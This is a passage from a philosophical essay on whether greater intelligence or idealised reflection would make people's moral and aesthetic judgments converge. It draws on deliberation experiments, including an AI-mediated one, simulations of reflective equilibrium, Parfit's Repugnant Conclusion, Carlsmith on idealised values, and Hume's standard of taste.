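But averaging is a poor way to use that evidence. The average of Ben's 75 per cent and Anna's 33 is 54, whereas pooling their studies gives 60. The error can be larger when people agree. If two people have each read an independent study that favours harm 3 to 1, each is 75 per cent confident and the average is also 75, but together their evidence favours harm 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Ideal reasoners would want to know why their peers hold their views and how many of them rely on the same source, because the views of a million people with the same schooling may provide no more evidence than the view of one.

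The survey would also have to ask people what they thought before they deferred to earlier results. If everyone reported the view they had adopted from last year's result, this year's result would be the same, even if people had discovered something new since then.

A harder problem is deciding who counts as a peer. Ben may think that people who have never had a religious experience lack evidence about the sanctity of life, as colour-blind people lack evidence about colour, while Anna may think that religious experience distorts judgment. If each defers only to people whose moral sense they trust, the population will settle into two camps, each with its own consensus. They would have to settle much of their disagreement before they could agree on who counts as a peer.

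Deference also makes sense only if the question has a right answer. Aumann observed that it is reasonable for two people to reconcile their probabilities as a way of exchanging information, but not if the difference between their priors is innate. If the difference between Carla's preference for contentment and Dev's for awe is also innate, learning that 70 per cent of people prefer awe gives Carla no reason to want it. Even a realist about value who adopted other people's view might not be moved to act on it.

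Philosophers have had something like this survey since 2009, and few had changed their views by 2020. Most seem to think that their own arguments deserve more weight than the number of colleagues who hold each view. Augmented people might be humbler, but greater intelligence could also make them better at finding reasons not to regard their opponents as peers.

### Groups that grow more extreme

The people in experiments on discussion fall far short of these ideals. One of the oldest findings is group polarisation, in which members of a like-minded group hold a more extreme version of their shared view after talking. David Myers and George Bishop grouped high-school students with similar racial attitudes and reported in 1970 that discussion made the prejudiced groups more prejudiced and the unprejudiced groups less so.

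In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. On all three subjects, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group became more alike, while the gap between the cities grew. This happened even when people gave their opinions anonymously, so they were not merely trying to please the group.

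Some of this polarization may be rational. Two people who are each 75 per cent confident of something, on independent evidence, should both move to 90 per cent when they talk, and a group of liberals will mostly hear arguments for liberal conclusions that they hadn't thought of. They would be wrong to forget that a group in Colorado Springs is coming up with equally new arguments for the other side. More intelligent people might correct for the arguments they were not hearing. Or they might examine only the unwelcome arguments, as Kahan thought numerate people do.

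It is hard to tell whether people's values changed in these studies. Opinions about a climate treaty depend largely on beliefs about its costs and effects. Racial prejudice and approval of civil unions are closer to values, and both changed, but the researchers did not measure people's factual beliefs separately. The results do at least count against the idea that discussion always brings people closer to agreement. If augmented people talked mainly to others who shared their outlook, each group could approach consensus while the population as a whole became more divided.

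### A weekend of deliberation

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed the deliberative poll to avoid this. Organisers recruit a representative sample, give everyone balanced briefing papers, and mix people with different opinions in small groups led by moderators. The groups also question experts from rival sides.

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend, in an experiment called "America in One Room". The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021).

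The parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each side's feelings towards the other also warmed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

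These changes are much larger than most political campaigns achieve, but they are in support for policies, which can change without a change in values. A Democrat who learned that the bonds would cost a great deal and do little for poor children could drop the idea and care about poor children as much as before. A Republican may have learned how long a legal application takes, or may have begun to give immigrants' interests more weight after talking to people who knew immigrants. The poll did not distinguish between these explanations. The warmer feelings are closer to a change in values, though people can like their opponents more without sharing their principles.

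Other deliberative polls suggest that people often come to agree about what the question is. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) compared participants' rankings of policy options before and after deliberation. Suppose a town can spend a low, medium or high amount on its hospice. If everyone thinks the question is how much to spend, nobody who most wants high spending will rank medium last. After deliberation, participants' rankings fitted this kind of pattern better, but participants did not in general agree more about which option was best. More intelligent people might likewise find it easier to say exactly where they differ.

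### An AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with machine help. The researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it on 5,734 British residents, mostly in groups of about five.

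Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system held a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The members, who never spoke to one another, ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions that took account of the criticism.

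Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. That preference is about wording, since a person can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement. But participants' positions also shifted. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. If everyone takes a side, that means roughly one extra person joined the majority in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

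Participants' reports suggest that both wording and opinion were involved. They said their view had not changed in 60.3 per cent of rounds and had moved towards the group's in 30.1 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent they said the group's final statement expressed their present view better than their original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants reported no change of mind but preferred the group's words to their own.

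Tessler and colleagues also ran a version without a mediator, in which people rated one another's opinions. Agreement did not change. This is weak evidence against deference, since people who treated their peers' opinions as information should have changed their own after reading them.

In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. The table lists some of the proposals and the percentage who agreed with each.

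| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. The evidence for the last two shifts in the table was weaker than for the first two. On asylum, support rose but the assembly ended up almost evenly divided, so people moved in the same direction without getting closer to consensus.

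The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, so corrections from an official source can't explain why participants changed their minds. They may still have picked up facts, or supposed facts, from one another's arguments. The questions asked what Britain should do, and the answers combined beliefs with values, as in Fishkin's poll. To separate the two, researchers could ask each person how likely a policy is to do harm and how likely harm would have to be before they opposed the policy. If only the answers to the first question converged, the participants would be in the same position as Anna and Ben. Participants gave their final ratings immediately after the session, so the study doesn't establish whether the changes lasted.

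Later work has focused on the design and purpose of such systems. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report no new experiment but propose using the system for 1,000 people by finding common ground within groups of ten, then within clusters of those groups, then across the clusters. They warn that a system rewarded for winning endorsement from a large population might produce short, bland statements. Nearly everyone can endorse such statements, so their popularity would reveal little about people's values.

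*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to work out and defend their own views. The paper adds that participants need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though the study did not show them what such a system could produce.

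*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because no one has enough attention to read and reply to thousands of others. The representatives might agree quickly. But Ben would not have heard the arguments that persuaded his representative, and might still condemn the law it had accepted for him.

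## Whether reflection ends in the same place from different starting points

If Ben heard every argument himself and thought about them for as long as he liked, he might come to share Anna's view of euthanasia or reach a different view that was just as consistent. Nobody can watch people reflect without error or time limits, so philosophers have begun to simulate reflection on computers. In one set of simulations, reflection brought views closer together, but most pairs of reasoners still held conflicting views. In another, the views of reasoners who started from the same principle diverged.

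### Principles and judgments

Nelson Goodman described the method behind these simulations in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), as a way to justify rules of inference. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Rawls applied the idea to moral principles and judgments about cases in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point reflective equilibrium. He wanted people to begin with considered judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those made in circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation. Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, but declined to guess.

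In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath split his question into whether one person, starting from one set of judgments, could reach only one equilibrium, and whether people who start from different judgments would all reach the same one. If Ben could reach several equilibria from his own starting point, he might not reach the same one as Anna. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that each person can reach only one. They still think that people with different starting points could follow the method perfectly and reach different equilibria, as Street's coherent eccentrics would.

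### A score for a moral view

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. A topic consists of a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and their theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. A formula scores each combination of commitments and theory:

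Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

- A, for account, measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's commitments.
- S, for systematicity, is higher when a theory has fewer principles and more implications.
- F, for faithfulness, measures how far the person has kept their original commitments.

The three weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1. The person picks the theory that scores best given their commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

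Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the process with four sentences:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

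Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Suppose someone starts by accepting the first three. If the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, they adopt sentence 4 as their theory and give up sentence 2, the view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

Other weights reverse the result. Each measure has the form 1 − x². For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. Someone who keeps sentence 2 needs three principles to imply four sentences (the fourth is the denial of sentence 4), so their theory scores 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. For faithfulness, x is the share of the topic's sentences on which the person has dropped or reversed an original commitment. Reversing a commitment on one of four sentences gives 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94.

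| | Adopts sentence 4, gives up diverting | Keeps diverting, rejects sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.94 | 1 |
| Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | **0.994** | 0.913 |
| Z with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.975 | **0.988** |

Two people could therefore start with the same commitments, know the same arguments, make no mistakes and still disagree about the trolley, because one cares more about a tidy theory and the other about keeping their original judgments. The method doesn't set how much weight to give each. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article supplied the four sentences, used this case to give up her earlier view that the bystander may divert the trolley, whereas most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey would divert it.

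### How often simulated reasoners agree

Freivogel then gave everyone the same weights, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and varied the starting points. He generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments, and paired each topic with two random sets of starting commitments. He counted a run as successful only if it ended in the best-scoring state available, with a theory that implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 succeeded.

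In 10,440 of the successful runs, or 77 per cent, the person could reach only one end point. In the rest, two or more adjustments sometimes scored equally well, and choosing differently between them led to different end points. So even Kelly and McGrath's concession about individuals fails in nearly a quarter of these runs.

People with different starting points reached the same end point less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single end point, 648 (27 per cent) shared it. This is a strict test, since it requires two people to agree on every sentence. Freivogel also asked whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of pairs could before reflecting, compared with 31 per cent afterwards.

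Some of that increase has little to do with people moving towards each other. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, so they couldn't be compatible with anyone else's until the people holding them resolved the contradictions. Reflection also drove some people apart, and 17 per cent of the pairs that were compatible at the start ended in conflict. This happened when any theory covering both people's commitments would have been very unsystematic, so each person chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's.

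In a further experiment, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried every possible starting set. A person can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1, or 2,186, sets that take a position on at least one of them. In the median topic, 870 of these sets led to a successful run, and those runs reached only 22 different end points. Reflection therefore eliminated most of the original variety. But in all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to at least one end point and its negation belonged to another. If people start from sufficiently varied commitments, the method doesn't guarantee agreement on even one question.

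Consensus also depends on how many people reach each end point. In one topic that Freivogel describes in detail, 1,143 starting sets led to 22 end points. A median of 23 starting sets led to each end point, but the average was at least 52, so a few end points were much more common than the rest. Real people also don't start from random commitments. Almost all of them think that pain is bad, for example, and in the simulations people who began with more similar commitments tended to finish with more similar ones. The 27 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often two humans would agree.

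### One case at a time

Beisbart and colleagues let a person survey the whole topic at once, but real people usually meet moral questions one by one, as when a philosopher invents a new thought experiment or a patient makes an unusual request. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They describe each case by the answers to five yes-or-no questions about it. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is how many answers can differ from the central case's before the principle stops applying. Some cases also prompt an intuition. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore it, postpone the case, or change the central case or the tolerance.

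The choice can have lasting effects. Suppose two doctors, Ines and Jonas, start with the same principle about assisted dying, that a doctor may help a patient whose case differs in at most one way from a central case. In the central case, the patient is terminally ill, is in severe pain, has asked repeatedly and has the family's support. Ines and Jonas then meet a patient who is in severe pain and has asked repeatedly, but who isn't terminally ill and whose family objects. Both feel that the doctor should help, but the case differs from the central one in two ways, so their principle doesn't allow it.

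Ines decides that terminal illness was never essential and makes a patient without one her new central case. Jonas decides that the family's support was never essential and makes a patient without it his. Each has made the smallest change that fits the intuition. The next patient is terminally ill and has asked repeatedly, but isn't in severe pain, and the family objects. This case differs from Ines's new central case in three ways and from Jonas's in one, so she refuses the request and he agrees to it. They disagree even though they began with the same principle, had the same intuition and met the same cases in the same order.

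Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who could choose among 128 principles. When the ten started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they started with the same principle, they reached fewer, but they still diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another opportunity to choose differently. Agreement was common only when they also considered the cases in the same order, had equally many intuitions, responded to conflicts in the same way, and ranked the features of a case in the same order of importance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to share all of this.

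Baumgaertner and Lassiter's measure makes disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Suppose two people have the same central case, but one tolerates one difference from it and the other tolerates two. They reach the same verdict on 22 of the 32 possible cases but count as having different equilibria. However, when the researchers checked whether people had narrowly missed agreement, they found that most had not.

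A more serious limitation is that people in the model can never reverse a verdict. Once Ines has refused a patient, every principle she later adopts must fit that refusal. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that each person eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. Real people can reconsider, though the order effects among philosophers suggest that trained reasoners don't always undo such accidents.

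Neither simulation includes discussion. Freivogel expects people to reconsider when they discover that they have reached very different equilibria, but leaves open whether this would bring them together or polarise them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared their principles and verdicts with each other would agree faster and more reliably. They compare this to courts, which try to keep each ruling consistent with earlier ones. Precedent would help Ines and Jonas agree, but what they agreed on would depend on whose patient came first.

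### Agreement on justice alone

In the best case, every citizen in Rawls's overlapping consensus would reach an equilibrium that included the same conception of justice. Rawls called this full reflective equilibrium. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version of the model to study when it is likely. Each simulated society had 12 everyday moral judgments, four comprehensive doctrines that supported or denied those judgments, and one political conception of justice. Lohse varied the logical relations between the doctrines and the conception, and ran the process 70,000 times.

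On average, people accepted the conception of justice in 34.7 per cent of runs. That average includes some logical relations that may never hold between a real doctrine and a conception of justice, so the effects of the realistic ones are more informative. People accepted the conception in 33.5 per cent of runs if none of the four doctrines implied it, and in 74.5 per cent if all four did. Nobody accepted it if all four contradicted it or if all four were neutral.

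Rawls assumed that each doctrine would have to support the shared conception, and these results fit his assumption. But the result for neutral doctrines largely follows from the simulation's setup. Lohse's citizens begin with no political opinions, so only a doctrine can give them a reason to accept a conception of justice. A real citizen may be sure that people deserve a fair trial before asking what her religion implies about it. Lohse proposes adding such judgments, along with rival conceptions of justice. The rivals would probably make agreement harder. Even without them, and with all four doctrines in support, about a quarter of runs ended without acceptance, which is well short of consensus.

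### What greater intelligence would change in the models

Augmented people could consider more possible views before settling on one. This would help in situations like Ines and Jonas's, since someone who could hold all 32 cases in mind would not need to commit to a view after seeing two. It would help Freivogel's reasoners less. His successful runs had already ended in the best-scoring state, so poor search did not cause the disagreement that remained among them.

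Finding good equilibria may not require a wider search. Lohse had people change one sentence at a time, because a list of 20 sentences and their negations allows about 3.5 billion combinations of commitments. He reports that in an earlier test by Flick, this method did about as well as a much wider search, at least when each argument had a single premise.

Intelligence might also change how people weigh the three desiderata. Freivogel repeated his simulations with other weights:

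| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Compatible pairs before | Compatible pairs after | Median number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 13% | 23% | 55 |

The starting percentages differ because different runs succeed under different weights. People agreed most when they cared most about systematicity and least when they cared least about it. The relation isn't perfectly regular, since raising the weight on systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 while keeping faithfulness at 0.10 left the share of compatible pairs at 31 per cent. But the general pattern makes sense, because a topic has fewer simple theories than complicated ones.

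It is unclear whether more intelligent people would care more about systematicity. They may enjoy abstract theories and be quicker to see what follows from them. But simple theories are useful partly because human memory is limited, and someone who could easily apply 40 principles would have less need for a theory with one. Even if people all preferred simple theories, they could agree on one that was wrong.

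Augmented people would probably also think of more questions. Freivogel mentions that one attempt to justify a precautionary principle, a rule about guarding against uncertain harms, involves more than 100 sentences. Even 100 sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of commitments, about 5 followed by 47 zeros, and many more chances for two adjustments to score equally well. Similarly, if Ines and Jonas noticed ten features of each case instead of five, the number of principles open to them would rise from 128 to 9,216.

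New arguments, by contrast, can reduce the number of possible end points. The four trolley sentences allow 16 combinations of yes and no, but the three inferences from sentence 4 rule out seven of them. Every further argument that everyone accepts as valid can rule out more. Whether augmented people would face more possible end points or fewer depends on whether they discovered new questions faster than they discovered connections between questions. The existing simulations can't settle this, because their random topics have a fixed size. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights, so they draw no general conclusions about the variants' performance.

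### When attractive principles conflict

Population ethics has some of the clearest cases in which beliefs conflict and logic doesn't settle which one to give up. Parfit presented one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and invented numbers can illustrate it.

Start with a million people who each have a wellbeing of 100, on a scale where anything above 0 is a life worth living.

1. Add a million people with a wellbeing of 50, without affecting anyone else. Their lives are well worth living, so the outcome seems no worse than before.
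2. Now change everyone's wellbeing to 80. Total wellbeing rises from 150 million to 160 million and the inequality disappears, so the outcome seems better.

It follows that two million people with a wellbeing of 80 are better than one million at 100. Each time we repeat the two steps, the population doubles and everyone's wellbeing falls by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about a trillion people with a wellbeing of just over 1. If every step was sound, this outcome is better than the one we started with. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

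Anyone who wants to avoid it has to give up something else. They can say that adding happy people makes an outcome worse, that an outcome with both more equality and more total wellbeing isn't always better, or that outcome A can be better than B, and B at least as good as C, without A being better than C.

One might hope that a cleverer theory would avoid the choice. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) proved, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, that no theory of a certain broad kind can. His theorem covers theories that rank populations by the wellbeing of their members. It assumes three modest conditions, one of which is that if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the population with the better-off people is better. Arrhenius showed that any theory that meets all three conditions implies at least one of the following:

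- the Repugnant Conclusion;
- that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with lower average wellbeing;
- that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living.

Augmented people would all see that the theorem is valid, probably within seconds. They would then have to accept one of the three conclusions or reject one of the conditions, and the proof favours none of these options. In terms of Freivogel's model, the theorem rules out the combination most people would like to keep, and each person's original commitments and weights determine what they keep instead.

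Better thinking could still make one option, the Repugnant Conclusion, easier to accept. Michael Huemer argued in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that the conclusion is true, and that our intuitions against it are unreliable partly because we can't grasp very large numbers. If he is right, people who could grasp the difference between a million lives and a trillion should find the conclusion less repugnant. If they didn't, that would count against his explanation.

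In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They did not all accept the conclusion itself, and each could still decide how much it counts against a theory.

### Which idealised self has authority

If one person's reflection can end in several places, subjectivists who appeal to idealised reflection have a problem, because it is unclear what "the view that person would hold after idealised reflection" refers to. Carlsmith had treated this kind of subjectivism as something like his best guess about ethics, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive.

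Suppose one possible future Ben spends a century in a monastery, and another spends a century as a doctor caring for dying patients. Both know all the facts, reason flawlessly and have consistent values, but the monk condemns euthanasia and the doctor accepts it. If nothing makes one of these futures the correct idealisation, Ben's idealised values are indeterminate. Ben could choose the future he now admires more, but that would be circular, because he would be relying on the values that idealisation was supposed to correct. If he treats either man's verdict as already binding, he is being passive, because he is trying to discover an answer that he has to decide for himself.

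Carlsmith also doubts that we would always want to defer to a far more intelligent version of ourselves. He imagines choosing whether to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass or the favourite world of "galaxy Joe", a vastly enhanced version of himself. He considers the puppies a fairly safe bet because he can already see what is good about them. A defender of deference can reply that a child might say the same about sweets. But the child will later understand why the adult prefers something else, whereas Carlsmith may have no way to check whether galaxy Joe has understood more or merely come to want something strange.

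One way to reduce the risk is to proceed in small steps. Ben might trust a version of himself with one more year to think, who would in turn trust a version with another year, and so on. Each Ben would approve the next, and none would have to defer to a stranger. But Ines and Jonas also changed their principle by the smallest step available, and each approved of the result. Depending on which small, sensible steps he took, Ben could end up with either the monk's values or the doctor's.

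Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and must actively create themselves, often now. They decide how much authority to give idealised versions of themselves. On this view, whether Anna and Ben would agree after idealised reflection may have no single answer, since she might agree with Ben the doctor but not with Ben the monk. If Ben were actually augmented, he would live only one of those lives, and whether he came to agree with Anna could depend on which one.

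## Whether taste in art and beauty would converge

Ben the monk and Ben the doctor would probably like different music as well, and few people would conclude that either was mistaken. Florian Cova and colleagues (2019) asked more than 2,000 people in 19 countries about disagreements over beauty. The answers varied between countries, but most participants did not think their own judgment could be correct and a conflicting one mistaken.

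If taste is only a matter of feeling, there are no errors of taste for better thinking to correct. But people argue about films for hours and wince at what they loved when they were 15, which suggests they think taste can improve, even if it rests on feeling.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from a conflict within common sense. A feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself, so it seems that nobody's feeling about a poem can be wrong. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who considers John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, Milton's equal. Hume observes that we treat tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, but not when one is much better than the other.

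Hume thinks some qualities in objects naturally please people and others displease them, but that people often fail to notice these qualities. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

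The key found in the wine barrel proved that the kinsmen really had tasted iron and leather. Hume thinks a critic can sometimes offer similar proof. The critic states a principle, shows an opponent that it fits works the opponent already responds to, and then shows that it also applies to the disputed work. For example, someone who finds one song dull because it repeats itself may have to admit that his favourite song is just as repetitive.

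Each kinsman also missed what the other had tasted. With better palates, both would have noticed the leather and the iron and agreed about what was in the wine. They could still have disagreed about whether the iron made it worse, since some drinkers might enjoy a hint of iron. Hume assumes that people in a sound state mostly like and dislike the same qualities. If he is wrong, people with perfect perception could agree about what a work is like and still disagree about how good it is.

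Hume's true judge has five traits: good sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small or mixed qualities), practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such judges.

Augmentation could strengthen most of these marks. Sharper senses and attention would improve delicacy. Faster reading and better memory would help with practice and comparison. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes about 3,100 and forgets most of them, whereas an augmented reader might compare 30,000. Good sense includes being able to hold the parts of a large work in mind and see how they fit together, which depends on memory and reasoning.

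Augmentation would help least with prejudice. Hume's examples are people who judge an old play by modern manners, or a new one by whether they like the author. Historical knowledge would help the first group, but envy could still bias a more intelligent critic against a rival's play.

Hume expected the verdicts of good judges of art to prevail over time. He observed that Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome, still pleased readers in Paris and London 2,000 years later. Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes each lost ground to other philosophers, while Virgil and Terence kept their admirers. On this evidence, we might expect augmented people to agree about poetry before they agree about ethics.

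The evidence that taste converges is weaker than Hume thought. He thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife. But Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and few people outside universities read Addison. Schools also taught Homer and Virgil for centuries, so their survival does not show that each generation independently reached the same verdict.

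### Differences that no training removes

Hume accepts that two kinds of difference would remain even among good judges, one of which comes from temperament. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, because we choose authors as we choose friends. One reader prefers the sublime and another the tender, much as Dev values awe and Carla values contentment. Hume calls such preferences innocent and thinks it pointless to argue about them.

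The other kind of difference in taste comes from the manners and opinions of a particular age and country. Readers enjoy characters who live as they do, and find it harder to warm to a princess who fetches water from a spring. Hume says a person of learning can make allowance for unfamiliar manners, so augmentation should reduce this kind of difference. It would not reduce the differences that come from temperament unless it also changed people's temperaments.

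Hume thinks these differences affect how much good judges admire a work but don't erase the boundary between good and bad. He makes an exception for morality. If a poet describes cruelty without showing disapproval, Hume counts this as a real flaw in the poem, and he admires the rough heroes of Homer and the Greek tragedians less because of it. On his view, augmented people who disagreed about ethics would also disagree about any art that takes a moral stand.

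Scholars dispute how much disagreement Hume would allow among true judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some read these judges as perfect critics who never differ, while others think he meant real people with unavoidable preferences. Hume's critics also accuse him of circularity, because he seems to define the best art as what true judges endorse and true judges as those who endorse the best art. Defining true judges by Hume's five marks avoids the circle, but someone must still decide whether a critic's taste is delicate enough or whether the critic has made the right comparisons. Two groups of augmented critics could each claim to have the five marks and deny that the other group did.

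### Why anyone should care what good judges like

Immanuel Kant agreed that judgments of beauty rest on pleasure, but he argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that someone who calls a rose beautiful also claims that everyone ought to agree, whereas someone who says they enjoy a wine speaks only for themselves. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, explains that Kant justifies this demand for agreement by appealing to a "common sense", an ideal way of feeling that would entitle a person to speak for all. Kant's claim is about how people ought to respond, so it doesn't predict that augmented humans would come to agree about beauty.

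The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked in 2002 why ordinary people should care what ideal critics like. Oliver, an invented character in Riggle's paper, loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. If he learned that every ideal critic prefers Mozart to Radiohead, Levinson would reply that ideal critics can fully appreciate masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time, so they know which works offer the most rewarding experiences, and that Oliver would gain by learning to respond as they do.

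This resembles Mill's test for the better of two pleasures and raises a similar difficulty, because the reward may be available only to someone whose taste has already changed. Riggle argues that Oliver also has something to lose, since Proust and Radiohead are part of his life in the way close friends are. Riggle quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home and did not envy Italians their skies. Love for one kind of beauty can weaken the wish to look for others. Even if augmentation made it easy to acquire a critic's taste, some people would decline.

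Levinson worried that ideal critics would all have the same preferences and lose their individuality. According to Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, the reply Levinson trusted most was that critics could still choose different favourites among works they considered equally good. Riggle doubts that such choices would give anyone a distinctive aesthetic personality. But augmented people might reach this kind of agreement, accepting the same ranking of works while choosing different favourites among those ranked equally.

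Alan Goldman argues in *Aesthetic Value* (1995) that the personal element can never be removed from judgments of aesthetic value. Two critics may have all the qualities Hume requires of a good critic and still differ in taste, so that one finds a melody poignant and the other sentimental. Each verdict then holds only for people who share that critic's taste. If Hume is right, augmentation should produce one large group of critics who mostly agree, but if Goldman is right, it should produce several groups, each able to explain exactly why the others disagree with it.

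### How much taste people share now

To measure how far people agree, psychologists ask them to rate the same set of pictures twice. Some of the variation in ratings comes from pictures that everyone tends to like more or less. Call this shared variance S. Some comes from particular people liking particular pictures, and doing so consistently on both occasions. Call this private variance P. Changes between one person's first and second ratings count as noise. The private share of taste is then:

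P / (P + S)

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates the method. When people rated how dominant unfamiliar faces looked, the same person's two ratings correlated at 0.62, and two different people's ratings correlated at 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 gives a shared part of roughly 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent private. When people judged whether faces were male or female, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so only about 9 per cent was private.

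Johannes Hönekopp introduced this measure in 2006, in three experiments on the attractiveness of faces. He found that private taste influenced people's ratings about as much as shared taste did. Earlier researchers had thought people agreed much more, because they had relied on a statistic that is high whenever many people's ratings are averaged.

The beauty ratings in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* show how large the difference can be. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings of a standard set of images. The averages correlated at 0.976, which looks like near-perfect agreement. But the ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at:

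nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40 on average, the average ratings of two groups of 100 people should correlate at 0.985. Averaging cancels out private taste, so a population can have a very stable favourite that many of its members do not like.

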